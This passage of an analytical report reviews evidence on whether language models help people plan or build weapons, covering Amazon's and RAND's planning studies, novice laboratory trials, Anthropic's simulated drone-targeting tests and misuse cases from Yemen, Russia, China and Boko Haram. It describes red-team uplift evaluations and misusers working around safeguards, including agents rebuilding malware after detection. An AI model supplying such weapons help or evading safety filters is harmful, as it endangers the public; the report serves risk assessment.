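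As with Aum's obstacles, a whole plan is much less likely to succeed than any single stage of it. The graders rated each stage on the assumption that all the earlier stages had succeeded, and they considered the whole plan only at the end. If a plan had five independent stages, each with a 64% chance of success, the whole plan would have about an 11% chance of success.

Writers also couldn't ask about problems they hadn't noticed. Someone planning a toaster might get expert advice on winding the heating element but never ask how to insulate it from the case, and could end up with a plan for a toaster that doesn't work. A good adviser might raise the omission unprompted, but the study did not separate faults the model failed to mention from faults it mentioned but the writer ignored.

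The 69% also lacks a control group. The experts rated only work that people had done with the model, so nobody knows how often work done with a search engine would have earned the same rating. In the chemical domain, where the model did not improve the science, public sources may have been about as good. The threshold was also low. A domain met the expert-instruction criterion if at least 10% of its sampled cases reached expert level, and all four domains met it.

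All four domains also met the criterion for interactive instruction, with rates of 96% to 98%. The researchers measured this with a keyword search, which counted a conversation if one of the model's replies contained both a technical term and a word typical of instructions. This shows that the model gave instructions when asked. An autonomous planner would have to interact in much harder ways, such as asking a worker for a measurement, seeing that it is wrong and changing the schedule.

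### Who did the planning

People wrote every plan in the study, including those the model helped with. Participants held 6,829 conversations with the model, or about 19 per plan if all of them belonged to the 353 model-assisted plans in the final count. They decided what to ask, carried the useful parts from one conversation to the next and judged when the plan was finished. In an autonomous system, the model would do all of that.

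The researchers could have tested some of this with a fourth group, in which the model alone received the scenario and the blank form and the same experts graded what it wrote. If those plans had scored higher than Group C's, that would have meant the inexperienced writers were holding the model back. Lower scores would have meant the writers were contributing something the model lacked. In November 2026, FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reported that US government auditors had obtained plans for conventional attacks from four commercial chatbots and that experts judged the plans viable. However, there were only four tests, and the report mentioned no comparison group.

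Nobody carried out any of Amazon's plans, for ethical and legal reasons, so the experts had to predict how each one would go. Their low ratings could be too low or too high. Participants had six hours to write, while a real attacker might have months, and a competent planner who saw a batch fail could correct a fault that looked fatal on paper. But a person who lacks the practical skill may be unable to perform a step that reads well. Studies that observe novices doing harmless laboratory work with a model's help provide better evidence about this lack of skill than expert ratings of written plans do.

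### The retest and the unnamed model

After finding radiological uplift, Amazon added training examples aimed at the areas where the model had helped and updated the filters that screen its conversations. The researchers then retested the model against the same criteria and reported that it no longer exceeded them. They did not publish the scores.

Amazon's framework distinguishes a "maximal capability" evaluation, which measures the most a model can do, from a safeguards evaluation, which tests whether protections prevent users from accessing that ability. The retest was a safeguards evaluation, so its result is reassuring about what a customer would get from the released model. But it doesn't show that the model lost the underlying ability, which is what matters for whether models could plan production at all.

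The study does not name the model, but it was probably Nova 2.0 Lite, one of Amazon's own. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a Nemesys Insights study of that model with nearly 800 participants, which also found uplift only in the radiological domain. Amazon then strengthened its filters and monitoring. The two publications probably describe the same study, and the larger number probably includes people left out of the final analysis, though neither publication confirms this.

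Krishna and colleagues reported that Nova 2.0 Lite scored 29% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1%. The biological plans in the July study had a 7% rated chance of delivery, the lowest of the four types. If the July study used the same model, then a model can outscore specialists at troubleshooting experiments and still not make a novice's plan for a whole project convincing.

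The two publications are hard to reconcile on whether the model crossed Amazon's threshold. In the July study, the results for the radiological domain met all four criteria, and the threshold refers to "a CBRN weapon", which suggests that one domain should be enough. But Krishna and colleagues reported that Nova 2.0 Lite remained below the overall CBRN threshold. The answer had little practical effect because Amazon added safeguards anyway, but the unclear threshold gives the company some discretion over how it describes a positive result. Walsh warned in 2024 that when AI companies fund such studies themselves, they will continue to appear to have a conflict of interest. Anthropic has run planning trials on its own models and faces the same problem.

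### RAND's red-team study of 2023 models

For a couple of years, the best-known evidence on written plans was a study by RAND, an American research institute. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) tested two unnamed language models from the summer of 2023. Fifteen teams, most with three members chosen to combine experience in strategy, biology and language models, each had seven weeks to plan a biological attack. Each member could spend up to 80 hours on it, compared with six hours for Amazon's participants.

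The main comparison involved 12 of the cells. For each of four scenarios, one cell had only the internet and two had the internet and a model. Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 to 9. Mouton and colleagues then combined the two kinds of score into a measure of viability:

$$\text{viability} = \sqrt{\text{biological score} \times \text{operational score}}$$

Multiplying the scores penalises a plan that is strong on one side and very weak on the other. A plan with a 9 for biology and a 1 for operations would get a viability score of 3, while an ordinary average would be 5.

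Cells with a model averaged 3.30, slightly below the 3.52 average for cells without one, but the difference was well within what chance could produce ($p = 0.64$). No plan reached the "satisfactory" range, which began at 7. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond what the models of the time could help with.

Twelve plans are too few to rule out a useful effect. The published figures imply a standard error of about 0.45 points, so the data fit anything from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. A gain of 0.8 is a tenth of the range of RAND's scale, the smallest gain that counts as material under Amazon's rule. The study therefore makes a large benefit from those particular models unlikely, but it can't show whether there was a modest one. RAND announced that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack. Walsh thought this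 was an overstatement, because the researchers had tested only whether people could produce a plan.

Safeguards also affected the result. One of the two models refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the internet. The other was more willing to answer, but its users had to check what it told them. One cell thought the answers might have slowed it down, and another said its model "just saves time". The comparison measured how useful the models were with their restrictions in place, so it may understate what they knew.

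Mouton and colleagues added the three remaining cells to explore the effect of different backgrounds. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. Both had a model to help them, but their plans came last and third from last among the 15. The third cell, whose members were highly experienced with language models, had the best score of all, 5.24. Only four experts graded its plan, without the group discussion that lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. The researchers traced the cell's success in biology to diligent reading of academic papers and found that the model had contributed little. They concluded that who was in a cell mattered more than whether it had a model.

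The models of 2023 were too weak to make up for a team's lack of the right knowledge, but this is much less certain for later models. RAND itself later published a very different assessment, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which used a set of examples to argue that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Examples can show that a model has relevant knowledge, but without a comparison group they can't show how much better its users would do than people with a search engine. Amazon's later and larger study had such a group and found no material uplift in biology, though it too assessed only written plans. Mouton and colleagues expected the laboratory work that follows to be harder than the planning.

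## Laboratory trials with novices and the dispute over hands-on skill

A laboratory trial can show what happens when an untrained person tries to follow a model's instructions with real equipment, which grading written plans cannot. In the largest such trial, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025, the non-profit research group Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a working biology laboratory. The results surprised most of the specialists who had tried to predict them.

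### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial whose participants were mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models were the best that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered at the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

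The only laboratory training the staff gave was in safety. For each task, they gave participants an objective but no procedure, and participants had to pick what they needed from an inventory that also listed irrelevant materials. Participants could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence: growing cells, joining pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that stood in for a dangerous one. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). If one more person in the model group had finished, the rates would have been nearly equal.

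The model group did somewhat better at four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. This gap narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance ($p = 0.059$), but met it among people who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on every step except the last one in joining DNA. Models apparently helped people start and get further, but did not help more of them finish the sequence in eight weeks.

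### What so wide an interval permits

So few people finished that the main comparison could have detected only a very large effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

To get more out of the data, they pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in difficulty and in people's skill. It estimates a risk ratio:

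$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{\text{chance of success with models}}{\text{chance of success with the internet only}}$$

The estimated ratio for a typical task of this kind was 1.42. If the statistical model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval).

If a novice with the internet had a 20% chance of completing some task (an invented figure), a language model would raise that chance to 28% at the central estimate. It would raise it to 52% at the top of the interval and lower it to 15% at the bottom. Hong and colleagues estimated an 85.5% probability that models helped at all. A fivefold improvement is therefore very unlikely, but a doubling is possible, and slight harm cannot be ruled out. The researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison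 they had registered in advance.

The estimate also applies to individual tasks in a laboratory that was already built and stocked. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up equipment or combine the tasks into a single project. The trial therefore provides no evidence about those jobs, which take up much of the planner's time in a production chain.

Biologists, security experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to complete the core sequence. They overestimated both groups, so part of their error was underestimating how hard the work is for any novice. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high if a future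 trial found a fivefold uplift. That suggests they saw laboratory skill as only one of several obstacles.

### The Los Alamos pilot

The results of a much smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico slightly favour the models. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a task that takes about three days. All ten had the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model.

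On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about one time in four. After a second attempt, four people in the model group had succeeded. Romero-Severson and colleagues report a total of three for the other group, but they also report that only one more person in that group succeeded on the second attempt, which would make the total two. Experts helped anyone who got stuck, so neither group relied entirely on its instructions.

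With numbers this small, the researchers' observations are more useful than the success rates. While preparing the study, they tried a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and speech, and it frequently told volunteers to press a red button that did not exist. The o1 model seemed to avoid this mistake, but some of its answers were long enough to slow people down. A person at the machine can see that a button is missing, but it is much harder to recover from a wrong instruction whose effects appear only days later.

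### Why results on screen are so much better

Novices gain far more from models when the whole task is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments eight sets of problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. People with models were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models were of roughly the same generation as those in the Active Site trial, so better models can't explain the difference between the two results.

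Four of the problem sets had expert scores, and novices with models beat the experts on three of them. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and the study was small. Ten people without a science background answered the multiple-choice and written questions, and 47 with a technical background did the longer problems, usually one each.

Models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices with models scored 28%, while the latest models alone scored between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Those models were newer than most of the ones the novices had used, which exaggerates the gap, but Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern with models from the time of their study. The novices evidently failed to ask for or use much of what the models could have told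 them.

Laboratory work involves difficulties that a test question leaves out. A specialist who writes a question has already noticed the problem, picked out the relevant facts and put them in technical language. A novice looking at a dish of dying cells has to do all of that first. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded a photograph. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because a video shows hand movements that text can only describe. One mistake can also ruin a laboratory procedure, whereas an on-screen test still gives credit for every other correct answer.

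Novices also have trouble telling a good answer from a bad one. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

Bad advice was a larger part of the problem than the original results suggested. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, worked with RAND to examine the participants' conversations and notebooks from the DNA task. Before starting the laboratory work, participants had to decide which of the supplied pieces to combine and by which method, which they could do entirely on a computer. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports that many participants credited in the trial with requesting the right pieces had also requested several others, and then combined the wrong ones.

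| People in the model group | As the trial first counted them | After the reanalysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Chose the right pieces | 56 | 33 |
| Chose the right pieces and a suitable method | Not counted separately | 29 |
| Made the correct products | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those who had chosen correctly | 21% | 41% |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 ended up with a combination or method that couldn't have worked however skilful they were. The other 17 made workable choices and still failed, so the success rate among people who made workable choices was 41% (12 of 29). If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose well may also have been better at the laboratory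 work. Good advice might therefore have doubled the success rate on this task, but most people would still have failed to complete it.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make these mistakes. They also found that the mid-2025 models coped much less well with poorly written questions, which novices are likely to ask. Better advice should raise success rates in future trials, but the comparison with newer models measured the quality of their advice, not what novices could do with it.

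### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, is one of the best-known proponents of the view that lack of practical skill and poor organisation limit biological weapons work more than lack of information does. In the Hear This Idea episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she described how these problems had hindered both states and terrorists. Living organisms react to small differences in handling and can behave unpredictably, so people need experience to make even a written procedure work.

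Her best evidence is historical. She has recorded the recollections of people involved in Cold War biological weapons programmes, and argues that such programmes rarely achieved what their governments expected, however much they spent. These governments had textbooks and could hire scientists, so a lack of written knowledge does not explain the failures. Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and a trained virologist, also failed with biological weapons. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* extends the argument from individual skill to integration. Someone who has mastered each technique still has to connect the stages and keep a system of people and equipment running, and no trial with novices has tested that ability.

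In a 2025 RAND paper, Brent and McKelvey reply that safety assessments have assumed that biological weapons require tacit knowledge. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives for a 2011 attack without formal training in chemistry. They also review past efforts to document how scientists produce viruses, and argue that the "elements of success" in a technical project, including obtaining materials and performing procedures, can be put into words. To show that models could describe these elements, they questioned three 2024 models about a demanding virology task and judged the guidance accurate.

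The Norwegian case shows that a determined person can learn some dangerous physical work without a mentor. But it concerns chemistry, where Danzig thought a trained person could follow a recipe. Brent and McKelvey also picked a man who had succeeded, and people who tried something similar and failed are much less likely to appear in the record. The conversations with models have a different weakness, because the two scientists who held them could recognise a correct answer and ask sensible follow-up questions.

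Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also objects in *Bio hazards* that a user who needs a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. The Active Site trial supports her, since the wrong choices in the DNA task reached the bench uncorrected. An advocate of the RAND position can answer that the models of 2025 gave bad advice because they were not yet good enough, and that this is weak evidence about whether words can convey the skill. The reanalysis supports that answer. If models become reliable, the objection about bad advice will be much weaker, and her case will rest on manual skill and organisation.

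The evidence on manual skill is mixed. The trial's designers expected growing cells to be difficult because it relies on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. More than half of the novices managed it with only the internet, so this skill was easier to learn from videos and text than the designers had assumed. But 17 people chose correctly in the DNA task and still failed, which suggests that execution was also an obstacle. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale also thinks that moving from theory to practice remains difficult, Hindustan Times reported. A textbook alone can't teach someone to work out why a delicate experiment failed and how to fix the next one.

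Models may be able to put some of this practical skill into words themselves. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that models given records of experts' conversations described what the experts were doing more usefully than the experts could. Novices who read the descriptions gave better responses, although the improvement was in how caring they were. This supports Brent and McKelvey's claim that unspoken skill can be put into text. However, a conversation leaves a complete written record, while a technician's hand movements go unrecorded unless somebody films or measures them.

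Revill and Jefferson (2023) take a middle position, arguing that information and communications technology has partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. This fits the trials better than either strong view, and the novices' reliance on YouTube illustrates it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, still counts limited tacit knowledge and experimental skill among the significant barriers for non-experts, and describes the evidence on laboratory uplift as mixed.

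### When the model directs and the person obeys

Participants in the Active Site trial decided which task to attempt, what to ask, whether to photograph a failing experiment and when to give up. Under autonomous planning, the model would make those decisions, which could prevent some of the failures that Hong and colleagues saw. For example, the model could require a photograph after every step, so the worker would not have to recognise a problem before getting help. Since models on their own often outscored the novices using them, handing over the decisions might help considerably.

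Strict obedience to a model would also remove a safeguard. Participants could check a model's advice against a video, ask a second model or ignore an instruction that made no sense. A worker who only obeyed would have carried out every wrong choice in the DNA task. With the models of mid-2025, this might have lowered the success rate, but no trial has tested it. Researchers could compare how many novices finish when they use a model as an adviser and when they follow only its instructions.

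Even a perfect director would need a worker with enough manual skill. It could order more practice and repeat attempts and measure each result, but this would take time and materials. Participants in the trial had unlimited attempts at no cost to themselves, while someone working in secret would have to bear the loss from each failure. A skilled technician would probably fail less often than a novice, but would also be more likely to recognise the work's purpose.

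No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models seems to have been published by early November 2026. METR (2026) published the reflections of one of the Active Site trial's authors, who noted that four new frontier models came out while it was running. He wanted a new trial about every six months and thought the main obstacle was finding people able to run them rather than money, since the first cost only $1.9 million. He also warned that such trials may underestimate what models can do, because many participants are slow to learn how to use them. Trials of whether models help teams of experts would be even harder to run.

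The closest evidence on 2026 models comes from computer-based tests of laboratory decisions. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real drug discovery and genomics work, gave each model the evidence available at the time, and asked it to commit to the next step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The models interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next experiment, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge.

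An autonomous planner's central job is to choose the next step, and it would have to do so without the hint. The scores may be somewhat harsh, because the criteria followed what the laboratory actually chose, and a different choice might also have worked. Each model also had only one attempt at each task. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduced a similar test with 100 routine tasks, but it measures how well agents interpret raw results, not whether they could guide a person through the work.

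All of these bench trials were in biology, where a worker may have to wait days to learn that living material has gone wrong. A worker can measure a mechanical part as soon as it leaves the machine and report the result as a number. Hands-on skill is therefore probably a smaller obstacle for simple conventional weapons, particularly those assembled from ready-made components.

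## Weapon software written by Claude, in simulation and in real programmes

Some weapons are steered by software, which takes no manual skill to make. A model can write this software, run it in a simulator and read the results without relying on a worker to notice and describe faults. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes a test in which models did this alone for a simulated drone. This test comes closer to autonomous weapons engineering than any other published test, though it covers only one component of one kind of weapon. Anthropic released the results on 10 September 2026, together with a report on people who had used its Claude models in real weapons programmes.

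### How the drone tests worked

Anthropic set the models three tasks: flying into a vehicle, dropping a load on a target, and following a route when satellite navigation is unreliable. For each task, the model received a written brief, a workspace with basic programming libraries, and a simulated drone with a camera and imperfect sensors, flying in wind. The model had no internet access, no finished program to copy and no human help.

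The model wrote a program to fly the drone and then launched it. The program alone controlled the drone in the air, and the model worked only between flights. After each flight, the model received the outcome, flight path, sensor readings and camera images, which is roughly what a human engineer would collect. It decided what had gone wrong, edited the program and launched again.

In the vehicle test, a model had 12 launches in each trial. The starting position and the vehicle's place on the road changed slightly with each launch, so a program that suited only one flight would probably fail on the next. All the models faced the same variations, so their scores are comparable.

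Diagnosis is the difficult part of this loop. A drone might miss because its program lost track of the vehicle, or because the program tracked it correctly but steered badly, and a model that repairs the wrong fault wastes a launch.

Within this one task, the models chose an approach, tracked the results and revised the work, as autonomous planning requires. But people had already chosen the weapon, decided which component it needed, built the test environment and defined success. In the vehicle test, people also marked the target in the first camera image.

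### Hit rates against easy and hard targets

Anthropic tested four of its own models and Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The nine settings varied how the vehicle moved, how visible it was and what surrounded it. Each model had five trials per setting:

$$9 \text{ settings} \times 5 \text{ trials} \times 12 \text{ launches} = 540 \text{ launches}$$

| Model | Parked, highly visible vehicle | Vehicle moving at road speed | Low-contrast vehicle | All nine settings |
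| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 8% | 20% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 0% | 13% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 0% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 15% | 1.6% | 0% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |

The overall rates depend heavily on how many hard settings Anthropic included. About 48 of Opus 5's roughly 108 hits came from the easiest of the nine settings. No model could consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, took evasive action or stood among decoys.

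Every launch counted towards the score, including those made while the program was still rough. Opus 5's 80% on the easiest setting means it missed fewer than three of its 12 launches on average. On harder settings, the averages may hide some improvement, since a program that first works on the eleventh launch can score at most two hits.

Small differences between models could be due to chance, because launches within a trial share much of the same code. The 60 launches in a setting are therefore closer to five independent attempts than to 60. Mythos Preview's lead over Mythos 5 is about 16 hits, which could come from two unusually good trials. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between Opus 5's 108 hits and Sonnet 5's four.

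Anthropic traced part of Opus 5's advantage to how it worked. Opus 5 changed about 9% of its lines of code between launches, compared with 25% for Mythos Preview, which also restructured its whole program about five times as often. Smaller changes make it easier to tell which one helped. Opus 5 was also the only model to write its own simple simulation of the drone, which it used to check a program before using up a launch.

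That habit would be valuable in a workshop, where every failed test uses up materials. Stewart had assumed a person would decide when simulation code was needed, but Opus 5 decided this itself. Mythos Preview did not, despite its long time horizon on software tasks. Evidently, a model can carry out long software projects and still make poor use of a limited number of tests.

The models did better at dropping a load. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 dropped it within five metres of a stationary, marked target on nearly every flight, and Kimi K3 did so on 83%. When the target moved slowly, Kimi K3 succeeded on 53% of flights, while Sonnet 5 missed on most. When the target weaved in gusting wind, Opus 5 succeeded on 28% of flights, Mythos 5 on 7% and Mythos Preview on 4%, while Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 almost never succeeded.

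Navigation was a stricter test. Each model had 12 flights to develop its software, and Anthropic then scored the finished program on five flights in conditions the model had not seen. Every model except Sonnet 5 produced a program that, with a reliable satellite signal, flew the route and typically stopped within a metre or two of the destination.

The drones performed much worse when the signal became unreliable. When it dropped out, Opus 5's drone typically finished 15 to 20 metres from the destination, and about a third of its flights ended within five metres. The two Mythos models' drones finished just under 30 metres away. Drones running programs by Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 kept using the bad signal and finished more than 100 metres away. A false signal that drifted slowly caused problems for every model's drone, and none succeeded at the hardest setting. Both sides of the war in Ukraine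 have to expect this kind of interference, so a drone that works only with a clean signal would have limited military use there.

Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 and the two Mythos models could make their software reliable at easy to medium difficulty. That conclusion fits the load-dropping test much better than the vehicle test, for which it is generous, since the Mythos models hit an ordinary moving vehicle on a fifth of launches or fewer.

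### How far the simulation can be trusted

Anthropic described the results as "a floor rather than a ceiling". A motivated person could give a model internet access, existing software and real test flights, and could correct many of the mistakes that held the weaker models back. This is a good argument about uplift, which the tests did not measure directly, but a weaker one about autonomous production, because much of the extra help would come from a person.

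The simulator also made some things easier than they would be in a workshop. A drone that hit the ground was intact again for the next launch, so 540 launches used up no parts. The model received a complete record of every flight, whereas a real crash may destroy the instrument that recorded its cause. The simulated camera images were simpler than real ones, so cruder software could interpret them. In other ways the simulator was harsher than reality. Low contrast and camouflage were easier to create in it, and some real drones have better cameras or separate equipment for following a target.

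Anthropic is the only source for these figures, and it has an interest in how people read them. It sells the models that came first, second and third. In the same week, it accused Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Anthropic also ends its post on the drone tests by arguing that democracies should protect their advantage in AI chips. But it reported that its own Sonnet 5 came last, and a company gains little goodwill by announcing that its products can write weapon software. Another research group could build a similar simulator and check the ranking without using a real weapon.

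### Six operations that used Claude

Real weapons programmes have already used models for this kind of work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes six conventional weapons operations that the company says it shut down by banning their accounts. Three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The people involved used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Mythos models. Four of the operations developed weapons or military software, and the other two bought goods or gathered intelligence.

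| Operation | What Claude contributed | What people supplied | How far it got |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yemen: a guided rocket and two missile programmes | Flight software, simulation, research and code review | Hardware, goals, division of the work, and a field test | One test firing, apparently unsuccessful |
| Russia: a drone swarm | The swarm's control and coordination software | Electronic boards, wiring, training images and the overall design | Simulation, and software loaded onto real boards |
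| China: defence against torpedoes | A specification, a proposal of more than 200 pages and parts of the control software | The goal, and decisions about each draft | Documents meant to win approval |
| China: electronic warfare | About 16 software modules, over 12 versions | Military expertise and the scenarios | Software for planning the use of weapons |
| Russia: procurement | Supplier searches, price lists, tender documents and letters | Customers, contracts, money and authority to buy | Orders under way, one described as already shipped |
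| China: intelligence on directed-energy weapons | Research, analysis and draft briefings | The questions and the editing | Reports for senior officials |

The Yemeni cell came closest to using Claude as a full engineering team. Anthropic reported that the cell's members used Claude in place of human software engineers and ran several copies at once. One copy wrote code, another did research and a third reviewed the first one's code. The members assigned these roles and decided what to build.

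When the Yemeni cell fired a guided rocket, the test appears to have failed, and within hours the cell was asking Claude why. This was what Stewart had called technical assistance. Anthropic did not report the cause, so the fault may have been in Claude's software, in the rocket or in how the two worked together. Claude could work only with what the cell had managed to record and chose to pass on, whereas Opus 5 automatically received a full flight record in the drone tests.

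Anthropic found no evidence that the cell had put a working weapon into service, but it could see only part of the programme. The cell had also built simulation tools that did not depend on Claude, so closing its accounts would not have removed everything Claude had helped it make.

Anthropic assessed that the Russian drone project was the work of a small freelance team, not the state. The team's members claimed to have government funding, but Anthropic could not verify this. Claude wrote and tested code and saved it directly into the team's project files. The team loaded some of the software onto real electronic boards, a step beyond simulation.

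The team designed the drones to select targets and attack without a person's approval. That would make the drones autonomous in use, but it has no bearing on whether their production was autonomous. People chose the project, obtained the boards and connected them. Conversely, a model could in principle direct the production of a weapon that a person fires by hand.

In the torpedo-defence case, the user told Claude to review each of its drafts of the proposal as a hostile expert, then used the criticism to improve the next version. The drone tests used a similar loop, but there the check was a flight rather than more text. If Claude misunderstood something about the weapon while drafting, it could easily make the same mistake while reviewing. A good proposal may help a programme win approval and money, but it isn't evidence that the weapon would work.

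Claude's electronic warfare software ranked an opponent's radars and air defences and assigned jamming missions against them. At one point the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. This is serious military planning, but it concerns the use of existing weapons, so it reveals little about producing them. The same is true of the intelligence operation, though its user also tried to identify the suppliers of another country's weapon.

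The procurement case is more relevant to production, which starts with obtaining materials. A user who claimed to be the procurement manager of a Moscow design bureau combined Claude with programs that operate a web browser. The system collected prices and links for about 40 items per tender and merged the results into the bureau's records. Anthropic said this fully automated work that would otherwise have occupied a clerk. Claude also searched for suppliers in several countries and wrote to them.

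Much of what an autonomous planner would need for purchasing is therefore already in use. But a person still had to have customers, sign contracts and pay, and the goods were mostly finished products from a factory elsewhere. Some of the work had little to do with weapons, such as a contract to build a hospital for a National Guard unit. Anthropic could not confirm the final customers for some orders.

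### What Anthropic's records can and can't establish

Anthropic reported that the people in the four development cases already had access to the hardware they were writing software for, and expertise in it. This is most convincing for the Yemeni and Russian teams, which tested their work on real equipment. In the two Chinese development cases, Anthropic described documents and software but no such tests. None of the four cases shows what Claude could do for a group without engineers or equipment.

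Anthropic also chose these cases as the most notable and novel misuse it had found, so they don't indicate how common such projects are or how often they fail. People who gave up after a few bad answers would probably not appear, and Anthropic can't see the work of anyone who used only an open-weight model on their own computers. Its safeguards also blocked many of the Yemeni cell's requests, so an unrestricted model might have contributed more than these cases show.

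Outsiders have few ways to check any of this. As Anthropic pointed out, governments, United Nations panels and independent investigators used to uncover weapons programmes from recovered hardware and public sources. Several investigators can examine the same recovered rocket, but Anthropic holds the conversations with Claude. The Next Web attributed its account of the cases to the company. Anthropic shared intelligence with the authorities where it thought this appropriate, so unpublished confirmation may exist. Until some is published, there is more reason to believe that the projects existed than to accept Anthropic's judgements about who ran them and how much Claude helped.

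The hackers in the same report gave Claude much more independence than the weapons developers did. In most of the cyber operations, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people picked the targets and reviewed what it stole. A Russian espionage group had agents that checked whether security products had detected its malicious software and rebuilt the software if so. No one in the six weapons cases had a comparable loop running on physical hardware, probably because an agent can check immediately on a computer whether malware has been detected, while testing a rocket requires a rocket, a launch site and people to fire it.

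The report's five biological cases involved working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim that they intended harm. In one case, Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application for virus research in about an hour, including the hypothesis, experimental design and contingency plans. Carrying out the plan would still have required a laboratory, and nobody outside has graded its quality. In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with older, weaker Claude models, and Anthropic judged that most of the help was clerical. Both researchers had professional knowledge and institutional support.

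### Boko Haram's AI units

One source outside the AI companies is a study by the terrorism researcher Antonia Juelich of how the Nigerian armed group Boko Haram uses AI, which the University of Cambridge published in July 2026. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that she held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of the group's two main factions. The former members named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek among the tools they had used.

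Former members described using AI before, during and after attacks. They asked it to identify captured equipment, find faults in weapons and help design explosive devices. When trenches around military bases held up attacks, commanders asked AI how to cross them, according to ADF Magazine. One fighter told Juelich that after losing 60 of 200 men in an attack, the group had learned with AI's help that it sometimes made sense to send only 20.

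In an interview reported by eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, Juelich said both factions had "institutionalised" AI by creating special units to work with the models and organising training. Outside jihadist contacts provided much of the training, and one session brought together about 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools, so they passed questions to a commander or the AI unit, which asked the model and sent back an answer.

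This arrangement reduces one of the problems that novices had in the Active Site trial. A trained member of the unit can turn a fighter's vague description into a better question, and several people can benefit from one person's skill at using models. But the fighter still has to notice that something is wrong, and Boko Haram's commanders still do the planning and decide whether to follow the advice.

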